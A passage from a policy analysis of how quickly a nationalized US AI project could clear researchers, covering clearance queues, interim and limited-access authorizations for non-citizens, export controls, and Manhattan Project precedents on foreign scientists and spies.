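At a defense technology conference in June 2026, Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics and innovation at DCSA, said that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours". The headline of the news story, DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), makes the claim sound broader than it was. Nehmer described using AI for "little tiny decisions" and then passing the results to a person.

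According to Developments Today's *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role*, the software would help with paperwork, such as comparing records and flagging gaps, and assemble evidence for analysts to review and approve. People would still decide who gets a clearance. Nehmer did not name the software. He also said a purchasing reform would require DCSA to handle about 43,000 clearance requests a year. The agency did more than 13 times that many Secret and Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, so he may have meant mainly clearances for companies.

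DCSA already automates some final decisions through a service called eVetting, which applies fixed rules to simple cases and approves those with few or no problems. This lets some people in lower-risk jobs start work more than 20 days sooner. The service covers Secret cases and some positions of public trust. The council's reports do not mention such rules for Top Secret cases, and someone with parents in India and a former landlord in London would be a poor candidate for automatic approval anyway.

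Interviews are harder to speed up. Software can schedule them and summarize the notes, but an investigator still has to reach the applicant's neighbors and former bosses. Video calls would save travel, yet Overbaugh listed virtual interviews among the improvements DCSA still had to make. The agency does not expect to finish its new computer system and vetting process until 2028. Aschenbrenner thought a government AGI project might already be under way by then.

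Even if AI cut the adjudication of contractors' Top Secret cases from 126 days to zero, the average case would still take 117 days. To cut the whole process from months to hours, the government would have to drop the field interviews or hold them after giving people access.

### Mobilizing AI experts in a crisis

The most relevant study of how fast the government could bring in AI researchers is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in November 2025. It examines what would happen in an emergency if officials needed outside experts within days or weeks, for example after the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. The study draws on interviews with people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and reviews the legal routes for hiring such experts.

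The institute found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. It looked closely at three hiring routes. The first lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. The second lets agencies appoint consultants, who may not do work that regular employees already do. The third, Schedule A, allows more flexibility in the work but has no way to share the cost with the expert's employer, and government pay is far below what the labs offer.

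Clearances add to the delay. The institute estimated that a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information takes at least six months, and often closer to a year or more. It considered interviews a major reason, because they require so many investigators. Some of the wait can overlap with the hiring process, so the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the two.

A takeover could go faster or slower than the institute's emergencies because, in a contractor-run program, the government would need a contract with the lab instead of hiring anyone. Specialists told the institute that agencies can place an order under an existing contract within weeks, or two months at most, but choosing a new contractor under the normal rules can take up to two years. Officials can skip much of the competition when a need is urgent, and they presumably would in a takeover.

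Full ownership would expose researchers to federal conflict-of-interest law. It is a crime for federal employees to work on matters that directly affect their own finances, and the institute warns that even unvested company stock can create a conflict. If the government bought a lab outright, it would buy the researchers' shares in that lab, but many researchers would still own stock in a chipmaker or a former employer. Ethics officials would have to review each case. Temporary staff face more lenient rules, but only if they are expected to work 130 days a year or less.

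The institute's main remedy is a reserve corps of AI experts who get their clearances before any crisis. A government planning a takeover could likewise start clearing key researchers months ahead. It would need their cooperation and a legitimate reason to sponsor them, and the applications might reveal the plan.

### A queue of 2,000 people

Suppose a project submits 2,000 people for Top Secret clearances, 100 at the start of each week, and each case takes exactly 120 days. The first 100 people get their clearances on day 120. The last 100 are submitted on day 133 and get theirs on day 253.

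All 2,000 would have to be citizens. If citizens made up 44% to 75% of research staff, as in the estimates for a team of 1,000, the labs involved would have to employ about 2,700 to 4,500 researchers to include that many citizens. The calculation also assumes that everyone passes.

The results for the same queue are quite different at other speeds. The last column shows when a core team of 200, close to the size Aschenbrenner expected, would be complete if the project submitted its members in the first two weeks.

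| Time per case | First 100 cleared | Half cleared | All 2,000 cleared | Core 200 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days (government goal) | day 75 | day 138 | day 208 | day 82 |
| 120 days (example) | day 120 | day 183 | day 253 | day 127 |
| 146 days (government-wide, fastest 90%) | day 146 | day 209 | day 279 | day 153 |
| 243 days (contractor average) | day 243 | day 306 | day 376 | day 250 |
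| 365 days (Top Secret with compartmented access, slow case) | day 365 | day 428 | day 498 | day 372 |

The contractor average is the best guide for a lab that works under contract, which is the form of takeover that Aschenbrenner and Kuiken expected. Some people would finish in four or five months, and others would wait well over a year. The 146-day row is too optimistic for a whole lab because it excludes the slowest tenth, which would be 200 of the 2,000 people.

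DCSA could probably accept applications much faster than 100 a week. It carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, or about 2,700 a week, so the entire queue is less than one week's work. If the labs submitted everyone on the first day, the average case would end on day 243 and nobody would wait 133 days to apply. The practical limit would more likely be the labs' security officers, who would have to check 2,000 forms, and investigators in the San Francisco area, who would suddenly have thousands of extra interviews.

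Putting the core team at the front of the queue would spare some of them up to 126 days of waiting to apply, but their cases would still take an average of 243 days. If DCSA adjudicators decided each of these cases within two weeks of receiving the file, the average would drop to 131 days and the core team could be ready around day 138. This seems achievable for 200 people, since files probably sit untouched for much of the 126 days in adjudication. Also speeding up the investigations would save more time, although people with long histories abroad would still finish last.

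But priority cases do get stuck. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, was trying to rebuild its staff after cuts the year before. It had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. That is slightly more people than the hypothetical core team.

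Frontier labs release new models in less time than a Top Secret clearance takes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, in November. If a lab had submitted a researcher for a Top Secret clearance on the day of the June launch, she would get it in February 2027, at the contractor average of 243 days. Unless the rules let her keep working in the meantime, her knowledge of the lab's methods would by then be at least one model out of date. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, the wait is also nearly three times as long as the American lead that clearances are supposed to protect.

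## What work could people do before or without a clearance?

A US citizen with a clean application could start classified work within weeks on an interim (temporary) clearance. Non-citizens cannot get one. Their main route to classified work is the Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than the Secret level and probably takes at least as long as a full clearance. Most foreign researchers would therefore have to work on whatever the project left unclassified.

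A contractor-run lab would first need a facility clearance. The industrial security rules (32 CFR Part 117) let officials grant a company an interim facility clearance and let the company submit employees' clearance applications while it is still negotiating a contract. A lab could therefore start submitting applications before a takeover was final. But the rules forbid companies from requesting clearances just to build up a "cache of cleared employees," so a lab could not clear its whole staff years ahead in case of a takeover.

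### Interim clearances for citizens

According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency considers every contractor applicant for an interim clearance when the investigation begins, without the applicant having to request one. Officials can grant it only if they have found nothing that calls the person's eligibility into question. The U.S. Air Force's edition of the Defense Department's personnel security manual lists the minimum checks for the department's own staff. An interim Secret clearance requires proof of citizenship, an open investigation, and clean results from the personal history form, local records and the FBI's fingerprint files. An interim Top Secret clearance also requires a clean search of other federal agencies' records.

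Naturalized researchers would have more trouble meeting this standard. Officials who see on the form that an applicant's parents live in Shanghai may decide to wait for the full investigation. The Air Force also refuses interim access to anyone who claims dual citizenship. If an AI project copied that rule, an engineer who claimed both French and US citizenship would have to wait for a final decision.

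An interim Top Secret clearance lets its holder see Top Secret information needed for the job. A researcher with one could work on model weights and training code, unless the project had put them in a compartment. In that case, whoever controls the compartment would decide whether to accept an interim clearance. An interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, NATO secrets, or communications-security material, such as the keys that protect government networks. Under the industrial security rules, an interim Top Secret clearance covers these kinds of information only up to the Secret level, and only for people who already have a final Secret clearance.

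The National Security Agency does not allow interim clearances for its employees or for people assigned to it. If the NSA ran the project and hired the researchers directly, they would all have to wait for final clearance decisions. Avoiding that wait is one advantage of a contractor-run program under another agency.

ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?* gives a wait of 5 to 10 days for an interim clearance after officials receive a properly completed form. An archived Defense Department page from 2012, *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*, gave a usual wait of five days. Neither is a current official figure, and a sudden batch of 2,000 applications could take longer. An interim clearance normally lasts until the investigation ends, up to a limit of one year unless officials extend it. The average contractor case takes 243 days, which is within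 that limit, but a researcher who has lived in several countries might need an extension.

The main weakness of interim clearances is that officials grant access before they finish investigating. Suppose a researcher leaves her recent marijuana use off the form, and a former housemate mentions it to an investigator two months later. Officials can withdraw her interim clearance immediately. She cannot appeal the withdrawal, because the rules do not treat it as a denial, though she could contest a final refusal. By the time she loses access, she has spent two months reading classified results, and she will remember some of them.

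Interim clearances could still let much of a lab keep working. In the estimates for a team of 1,000, 255 to 485 US-born researchers would eventually get clearances. If all of them got interim clearances and no naturalized citizens did, about a quarter to a half of the team could work on Top Secret material within a few weeks.

### One-time and emergency access

People who already have a clearance can sometimes see information above their level. Executive Order 12968 (1995) allows this for up to 180 days if the need is unlikely to recur and officials record which information the person may see. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020) sets one government-wide policy for this kind of access, interim clearances and one-time access.

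Agencies can set tight conditions on one-time access to information above a person's clearance level. The Defense Health Agency's *DHA-AI 5200.01* (2020) limits this access to citizens who hold a current clearance and have worked continuously for the Defense Department or a cleared contractor for 24 months. They can go up only one level and cannot see compartmented intelligence, communications-security material, NATO secrets or foreign governments' information. According to USALearning, a federal training site, a government employee who has had one-time access must wait 365 days before getting it again.

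Officials could act quickly because these people have already passed an investigation. But few researchers at a newly nationalized lab would have a clearance to raise, so the provision would be more useful for bringing in outsiders, such as a supercomputer engineer with a Secret clearance who is needed for one Top Secret training run.

A separate emergency rule in Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, including those without any clearance, when there is an imminent threat to life or when defense of the homeland requires it. The order does not limit this to citizens. If a classified model were helping attackers shut down hospitals and a Chinese researcher understood its weaknesses best, the agency head could brief that researcher the same day. Officials would have to disclose as little as possible, and they could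 not use the rule to staff a project for years.

### Limited access for non-citizens

Agencies can use the exception for non-citizens in Executive Order 12968 only for a specific program or contract. They need a compelling reason, and investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life. The person can see information only up to the level the United States would release to their country. An agency head or a designated senior official can waive these requirements if doing so furthers "substantial national security interests". That power could matter in a crisis, much as wartime waivers did for the Manhattan Project.

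For contractors' employees, the usual form of this access is the Limited Access Authorization. The industrial rules reserve it for rare cases when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. The application, the Department of Defense's *DD Form 3134* (2021), must include the compelling reason for not employing such a citizen. A lab could make that case for the inventor of a new training method, but it would struggle to do so for an ordinary engineer if several hundred citizens on the same team could do similar work.

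The Defense Department's manual also requires the applicant to come from a country that has an agreement with the United States on security assurances, through which governments confirm one another's clearances. Canada has long had security agreements with the United States. India signed one on military information in 2002 and another on defense companies in 2019, and these may meet the requirement. China has no comparable arrangement.

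An authorization gives access to Secret or Confidential information for one project and ends when the project does. A cleared citizen must keep the material under continuous control, so the holder cannot wander through offices where colleagues discuss other classified work. The rules exclude:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data and related nuclear information
- communications-security material
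- intelligence information
- information that the United States has not approved for release to the person's country
- classified information from other governments

NATO secrets are also off limits, except to citizens of member countries who work on a NATO contract and whose governments certify their clearances.

Aschenbrenner described a project with networks built for Top Secret and compartmented material, so the ban on Top Secret information would exclude non-citizens from much of it. Even at the Secret level, a Canadian could read a classified training method only after officials had decided that it could be released to Canada. They could not approve that if the project was meant to keep its methods from every foreign government, however much they trusted the individual. Aschenbrenner also proposed an alliance with Britain, Japan and South Korea, which would make approval easier for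 citizens of those countries.

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the process. The employer first gets a written decision that the information can be disclosed, or an export license from the State Department. It then submits the application and a plan for controlling access. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application. If DCSA approves it, the person goes through the same investigation as someone seeking a Top Secret clearance, even though they can access information only up to Secret. Someone who has recently lived abroad may need extra forms for other countries. If investigators cannot check everything, the Defense Department's manual requires a polygraph to settle the remaining questions.

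A Limited Access Authorization would therefore probably take at least 243 days, the contractor average for a Top Secret case, and there is no interim version. If the holder sees classified information outside the approved project, officials must treat that as a security compromise. This could easily happen by accident in a lab where people post results in shared channels.

The number of authorizations in force does not appear to be public, although defense agencies send the Pentagon totals every January, broken down by access level, citizenship and place of work. Harris and Harris propose expanding these authorizations greatly, but without a public baseline it is hard to judge how far the system could expand.

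Some of the legal changes needed would be fairly easy. The Secret ceiling comes from Defense Department regulations, so the department could raise it by amending them. Executive Order 12968 separately limits access to what the government could release to the person's country, and that limit would still apply unless the president changed the order or an agency head made an exception. Even if both limits were relaxed, the project would need enough cleared citizens to supervise everyone it admitted.

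### Waivers for compartmented intelligence

Non-citizens need a different exception for Sensitive Compartmented Information. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) limits this material to US citizens, and only the director of national intelligence or a designee can waive that requirement. A waiver request must include a letter of compelling need based on specific national-security considerations.

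A waiver could give a researcher access to intelligence material that a Limited Access Authorization does not cover. The directive sets no deadline for a decision, so the wait would depend on how urgently the director treated the case. This might work for three or four indispensable people, but a lab with 300 foreign researchers would have to persuade the same office that it needed each one.

Naturalized citizens more often need a waiver because of their relatives. Before October 2008, a person's immediate family also had to be US citizens unless a senior official found a compelling need for an exception. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties* explains that the 2008 directive dropped the compelling-need test for these cases. The head of an intelligence agency can now accept the risk posed by, for example, a researcher's parents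 in India. Other agencies do not have to accept that decision automatically, so the researcher might face another review if the project moved to another agency.

The directive also allows temporary access to compartmented intelligence during national emergencies, hostilities involving US personnel, or other exceptional circumstances. This access ends when the circumstances do and cannot last longer than a year. A president who considered the AI race an emergency could use this provision to let citizens start work before their full investigations ended.

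### Technology control plans and export licenses

Unclassified research can still fall under export controls. Companies that employ foreign persons around controlled technology use a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may see what and how the company will enforce them. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover physical and information security, staff screening, training, management's commitment and the company's own checks on whether the plan works. Anyone the lab can legally employ could work under such a plan.

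Khawam and Schnabel, writing for Just Security, propose that AI labs screen staff according to how sensitive their jobs are. For most staff, labs would only confirm their immigration status and check their names against government lists. Labs would look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models or test whether models can help build weapons. People who could copy model weights or turn off a model's safeguards would face a review close to clearance vetting.

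Khawam and Schnabel also point out that an internal AI model can generate controlled information even when no file contains it, a problem that older control plans did not have to address. A missile company can record who opened a controlled drawing because the drawing is a file on a server. But if a foreign engineer asks an unreleased model for help with a chemistry problem and receives details of a controlled production process, the lab may have made a deemed export without anyone opening a controlled file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log prompts and outputs. The logs could deter misuse and help a lab find and report violations, but preventing the release would require software that blocks the answer before the engineer sees it.

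Where a license is necessary, the lab applies separately for each person and includes a resume. License exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employee who needs a license must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Executive Order 12981 gives the government 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, though time officials spend waiting for information may not count toward that limit.

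Arms technology falls under separate rules, and the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for it. Since a lab cannot always predict whether a model will produce this kind of information, Khawam and Schnabel suggest excluding some employees from tests designed to elicit weapons details, but letting them keep their general access to models.

Screening can also conflict with employment law. If a California employer hires an outside firm for certain background reports, it must tell the employee what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report. A suspected spy could therefore learn what investigators know. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the federal government keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

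A control plan can let a private lab's foreign staff keep working under moderate government rules. It helps them less if officials extend export controls to the model itself, as they briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Neither a plan nor an export license authorizes anyone to see classified information.

### Access to national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories have long combined secret weapons work with open science. Foreign scientists can work there on unclassified projects if the laboratory sponsors them and they gain approval through the department's access process. They may use scientific instruments and supercomputers, but this approval does not entitle them to classified information. Since 2025, a federal law has generally barred Chinese citizens from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants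 a waiver.

In a January letter, 11 Republican senators said that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received approval for laboratory access in recent years (Washington Times, 2026). The figure suggests that the government can admit many foreign researchers to its own sites, but it does not show how many worked on AI or how long they stayed.

The senators considered this a danger to the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to use the laboratories for AI. They asked the energy secretary to stop giving Chinese nationals access to any laboratory site, information or technology, arguing that the existing checks were inadequate and could overwhelm counterintelligence staff. Busy screeners could therefore delay an AI project at a national laboratory, and a policy change could exclude researchers the department had already approved.

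### Splitting the work

A project could also keep part of its work unclassified. Foreign researchers might clean publicly available text, write general software tools, improve data-center cooling or test products already on sale. They would not see classified training methods, experimental results or the weights of unreleased models. They could start as soon as the lab had decided what was secret and separated its classified networks and offices from its unclassified ones.

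Executive Order 12968 supports this approach. It requires agencies to clear only as many people as they need, and it bars them from clearing people just to let them move around a controlled building. Agencies can use a separate facility approval for employees who might accidentally overhear something classified.

The split would be awkward for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Suppose a foreign engineer writes software that removes low-quality web pages, and a cleared team trains test models on the results. If the test results are secret, the team can tell her which version of her software worked better but not why. She will progress more slowly than if she could study the experiments herself. After 100 such answers, she may also have worked out much of the secret training method. Officials could respond by telling her less, which would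 slow her further, or by classifying her work too.

### Faster citizenship

Naturalization would solve the eligibility problem, but the law's fast track for people who help national security is limited to five people per fiscal year. Under 8 U.S.C. 1427(f), the head of US intelligence and the officials in charge of immigration can waive most of the usual residence period for someone who has made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence work. The person must still have lived in the United States for a year and meet the other requirements, including holding a green card. A lab with 100 qualifying researchers would need 20 years to naturalize them all this way, even if they took every place.

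A separate law lets the CIA director and other officials give green cards to up to 100 people a year for national-security reasons. This could shorten the wait for an Indian or Chinese researcher in the ordinary queue, but not the five years of residence then normally required for citizenship.

Military service is another route to citizenship. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Nationals in the U.S. Armed Forces* (2026) describes how service during officially designated hostilities can qualify a person for naturalization. Section 329 of the immigration act waives the usual residence period in these cases. But a job at a defense contractor does not count as military service, and the armed forces are generally closed to people on ordinary work visas. Congress would have to change the law to give hundreds of AI researchers quick citizenship, and each would still have to apply for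 a clearance.

### Three researchers on one team

Suppose a Canadian, an Indian and a Chinese researcher work on the same pretraining team when the government signs a classified contract with their lab. All three have work visas but no green cards. Officials classify the training methods as Secret and the weights as Top Secret, and leave some data-processing work unclassified. The lab applies for Limited Access Authorizations for the Canadian and the Indian on day 1.

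| | Day 1 | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | Unclassified work, including most export-controlled technology | The same, with the authorization probably still pending | Probably Secret methods under supervision, if officials would release them to Canada |
| Indian | Unclassified work, with a license for some controlled technology | The same, with most license decisions made | Possibly Secret methods, if officials would release them to India |
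| Chinese | Unclassified work that needs no export license | Some controlled technology, if a license comes through | Still no classified work |

Once the methods they had helped develop were classified, none of the three could keep working on them. The Canadian would have the fewest problems with export controls, which exempt many transfers to Canadians. India has qualified for a broad license exception since 2018, so the Indian researcher would need individual licenses less often than the Chinese researcher.

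After two years, the Canadian researcher's investigation should be over unless something went wrong. The Indian researcher might have a harder time because officials would have to be willing to release the same methods to India. The Chinese researcher could be approved only if an agency head made an exception to the ordinary rules. None of the three could see the weights, and none would be close to citizenship.

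Green cards would change the outcome considerably. If all three had held them for four and a half years on day 1, they could use export-controlled technology immediately and apply for citizenship within six months. If the government then took eight months to naturalize them, the lab could submit them for Top Secret clearances in month 14, and average cases would finish around month 22. The Canadian might get an interim clearance within days of applying and return to the classified work, including work with the weights. The Indian might have to wait for the full investigation because of relatives abroad. The Chinese researcher might still be refused a clearance because of parents in Shanghai.

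## How did the Manhattan Project use foreign scientists?

The wartime Manhattan Project employed many foreign scientists, including citizens of enemy countries. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, let some people start work before investigators had finished checking them, and he overruled his security officers when he thought someone was essential. When he distrusted someone, he usually kept them in the project but restricted what they could learn and had agents follow them.

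### Starting work before the checks were complete

Army investigators carried out 400,000 background checks on potential Manhattan Project staff, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*. The FBI had no responsibility for investigating project staff until 1947, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, although AI Frontiers credited the FBI with rigorously checking every worker. The committee added that the project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly and could not wait for exhaustive checks.

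Early recruits to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, could start work with preliminary approval. In a letter about three of them, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that all had at least the "two-bit" clearance. He was sure the full investigation would find nothing wrong with the two he knew well.

By August 1943 Los Alamos also had a system of "vouching" for the "large number of persons essential to the Project" who could not get proper clearance (Military Policy Committee, *MPC Minutes*, 1943). The minutes do not describe the procedure, but presumably someone the Army trusted took responsibility for each recruit.

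In November 1946, Groves admitted some of this in a letter to David Lilienthal, who was about to take over the atomic program as head of a new civilian commission. He wrote that he had cleared some vital people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty. Others had started work before investigators had finished, and damaging information about some of them later came to light. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, reads the letter as partly an attempt to pass the blame to Lilienthal if one of these people caused trouble.

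The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) describes a stricter process, in which the security office cleared everyone before they started work, though clearance was often slow. The accounts are compatible if "cleared" included people who had a two-bit clearance or whom a colleague had vouched for. Today's interim clearances are a narrower version of the same idea.

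### How Groves cleared Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer was born in New York, but his politics were a security problem. In the 1930s he had given money to causes that Communists supported, and his wife and brother had been party members. He had worked on the bomb since late 1941 with only an interim clearance, and Groves knew this when he chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos in February 1943.

According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the National Counterintelligence Center's reprint of the Army's official account, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash reported on June 29 that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash was investigating Soviet espionage at Oppenheimer's former laboratory in Berkeley. He suggested replacing Oppenheimer or training a deputy who could take over, but he preferred that Groves warn Oppenheimer that the government knew about his past and assign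 him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash expected Oppenheimer to cooperate because success would make his reputation.

Groves visited Los Alamos and ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on July 15. After returning to Washington, he put the order in writing. He told officials to clear Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of the information they had about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project." In 1954, Groves was asked whether his security officers had advised against the clearance. He answered that they had reported they "could not and would not clear him" (quoted in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

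Groves could do this because he was responsible both for security and for finishing the bomb. He later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. Today's adjudicators are roughly like such an agency, since they are not responsible for meeting a project's deadlines.

### What each worker was allowed to know

Groves relied heavily on compartmentalization. The project's rules limited employees to the information they needed for their jobs, and they worked in small teams that could not discuss or inspect one another's work. About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian atomic programs, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union broad and vital information.

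The restrictions also applied between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share with each other. They named the people who could exchange it and ruled out any discussion of production schedules or the reactors that would make plutonium.

Inside Los Alamos, scientists could talk much more freely. Oppenheimer set up a weekly colloquium, which Groves disliked because it covered too much of the project. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes their compromise, which let scientists attend but not technicians. The colloquium helped people solve problems outside their own specialties, but it meant that a spy among the scientists could learn about most of the bomb.

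Some scientists thought the compartments did serious harm. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy was like working with three hands tied behind his back. Leo Szilard, one of the project's founders, told Congress that without compartments the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. That figure is hard to test, and Szilard had quarreled with Groves for years. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded that the Army was right to insist on secrecy but thought the secrecy had wasted talent and time.

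### Fermi and Szilard

Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen, had left Mussolini's Italy in 1938 and knew as much about nuclear reactions as anyone alive. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, withheld information from him while waiting for the Army's opinion. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* that it took considerable protest to persuade the Army to clear Fermi, and that the Army then cleared him only for a subordinate role in a small part of the work at Columbia University. In the summer of 1941 Fermi still needed a permit, renewed every 90 days, to travel to a short list of American cities.

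When the United States entered the war in December 1941, Fermi became an "enemy alien". Bush used Fermi's case to argue that the uranium project needed its own security system, because the Army and Navy were reluctant to clear enemy aliens. Bush got Fermi a full clearance in late 1942, around the time Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. Fermi became a US citizen in 1944.

Groves still restricted Fermi, who was not allowed to fly, or to walk alone in the evening, and had a bodyguard with him everywhere. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, says that the bodyguard understood Italian and that Groves told him to hide this and listen to Fermi's conversations. Even in 1944, officials worried that Fermi would return to Italy with the project's secrets.

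Szilard, a Hungarian, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and persuaded Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about it. He also ignored the chain of command and criticized the Army openly. In October 1942 Compton tried to move him out of the Chicago laboratory and worried that he would quit. Groves drafted a letter for the secretary of war to send, asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Compton and Szilard settled their dispute and nobody sent the letter (Wellerstein 2015, *The plot against Leo Szilard*).

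Groves had agents follow Szilard instead. In June 1943 he wrote that the surveillance should continue "despite the barrenness of the results", since one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. That August his superiors on the Military Policy Committee agreed to buy Szilard's atomic patents for about $25,000. They thought they might defeat the patents in court, but that a long case would endanger secrecy and upset the other scientists. In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating a petition against using the bomb, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*), but he never found any.

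Groves claimed in 1945 that he had kept Szilard on the project solely for security reasons. Gene Dannen, who has collected Szilard's papers, disputes this and says that Groves forced Szilard to choose between his patents and his job. But Bush had already made a similar security argument in February 1942, when he told the Navy that it was often better to bring a scientist whose trustworthiness was in doubt into the project, under oath and supervision, than to leave him without any control. If the bomb began to look achievable soon, he wanted to bring in practically every American physicist who knew the subject on the same terms. A citizenship rule applied to an existing AI lab would instead remove foreign researchers from the project and leave them outside its control.

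### Rotblat and the British Mission

In 1943 Britain, Canada and the United States agreed to work together on the bomb, and a group of scientists called the British Mission joined the American laboratories. Members had to be British citizens, so Britain naturalized the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch almost overnight. Joseph Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship because he wanted to go home after the war and rebuild science education. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves made an exception for him, and Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944.

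Rotblat left that December, once it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb program. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). His biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British also had a motive to push him out. Groves was angry that French scientists on the Canadian side of the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a Communist, and removing non-British members made the British mission easier to defend.

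For the rest of the mission, Groves's staff relied on written assurances from Britain that each member was loyal. They made no inquiries of their own because Britain was a sovereign country. Britain gave one of these assurances for Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis in 1933 and become a British subject in 1942. British officials had known since 1941 that the Gestapo had named him as a Communist, but they could not check this with Germany during the war, and the Gestapo was hardly a trustworthy source.

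### What the spies passed on

Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union, as did at least two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. None of them knew that the others were spying. Hall and Greenglass both supplied information about implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb to detonate a ball of plutonium by squeezing it with explosives.

| | Fuchs | Hall | Greenglass |
|---|---|---|---|
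| Born | Germany | New York | New York |
| Job | Theoretical physicist in the British Mission | Physicist, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos | Army machinist |
| Passed on | Detailed data on bomb design and uranium enrichment, and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb | Data on implosion and other parts of the bomb's design | Sketches of molds for the explosives, a diagram of the bomb and names of staff |
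| Outcome | Sentenced to 14 years in Britain | Never prosecuted | Pleaded guilty and received 15 years |

Fuchs did the most damage. American engineers had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, because they did not know which would work best. Fuchs had worked on the process that proved far superior, so the Soviets could avoid spending money on the others. He admitted in his confession, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, that he kept passing on information after he returned to Britain, until early 1949.

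Greenglass was a machinist without scientific training, and his sketches were much less useful. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the explosives, he could not supply it. Hall understood the physics, and his reports supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's.

The Joint Committee estimated that four spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The four were Fuchs, Greenglass, and two scientists who worked mainly in Canada, the British-born Allan Nunn May and the Italian-born Bruno Pontecorvo. The committee was not certain that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The estimate excluded Hall, because the government did not identify him publicly until the 1990s.

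The project's managers thought their counterespionage was working, and an internal history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information (Aftergood, 2014). Security agents caught several people at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories but did not learn about the espionage at Los Alamos until after the war.

### What a rule for US-born staff would have changed

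A rule admitting only US-born citizens would have kept Fuchs out and deprived the Soviets of their best source. It would not have excluded the American-born spies at Los Alamos, who included Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified in 2019. The Soviets would still have had Hall's data on implosion, though they would have had less to check it against. The committee thought that without Fuchs, Greenglass would have been far more important.

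Such a rule would have excluded Fermi, Szilard, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Emilio Segrè, as well as the British Mission. Wellerstein doubts that the project would have succeeded without its scientists of German, Hungarian and Italian origin, and he counts Fuchs among the important contributors. American scientists told the Joint Committee almost unanimously that they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues.

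The present citizenship rule would have excluded only some of the project's foreign-born scientists. Wigner, Bethe and Teller were all US citizens by the end of 1941. But Fermi and Segrè did not become citizens until 1944, so the rule would have kept Fermi from building the first reactor in 1942. It would also have excluded Fuchs, who was never a US citizen.

Refusing everyone with Communist ties might have kept out Greenglass, who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer.

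### The case of Qian Xuesen

Supporters of foreign researchers often cite Qian Xuesen, who was not part of the bomb project. Born in Hangzhou in 1911, Qian came to the United States in 1935 and became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Although he was a Chinese citizen, he had a clearance during the war, and in 1945 the Army Air Forces sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers.

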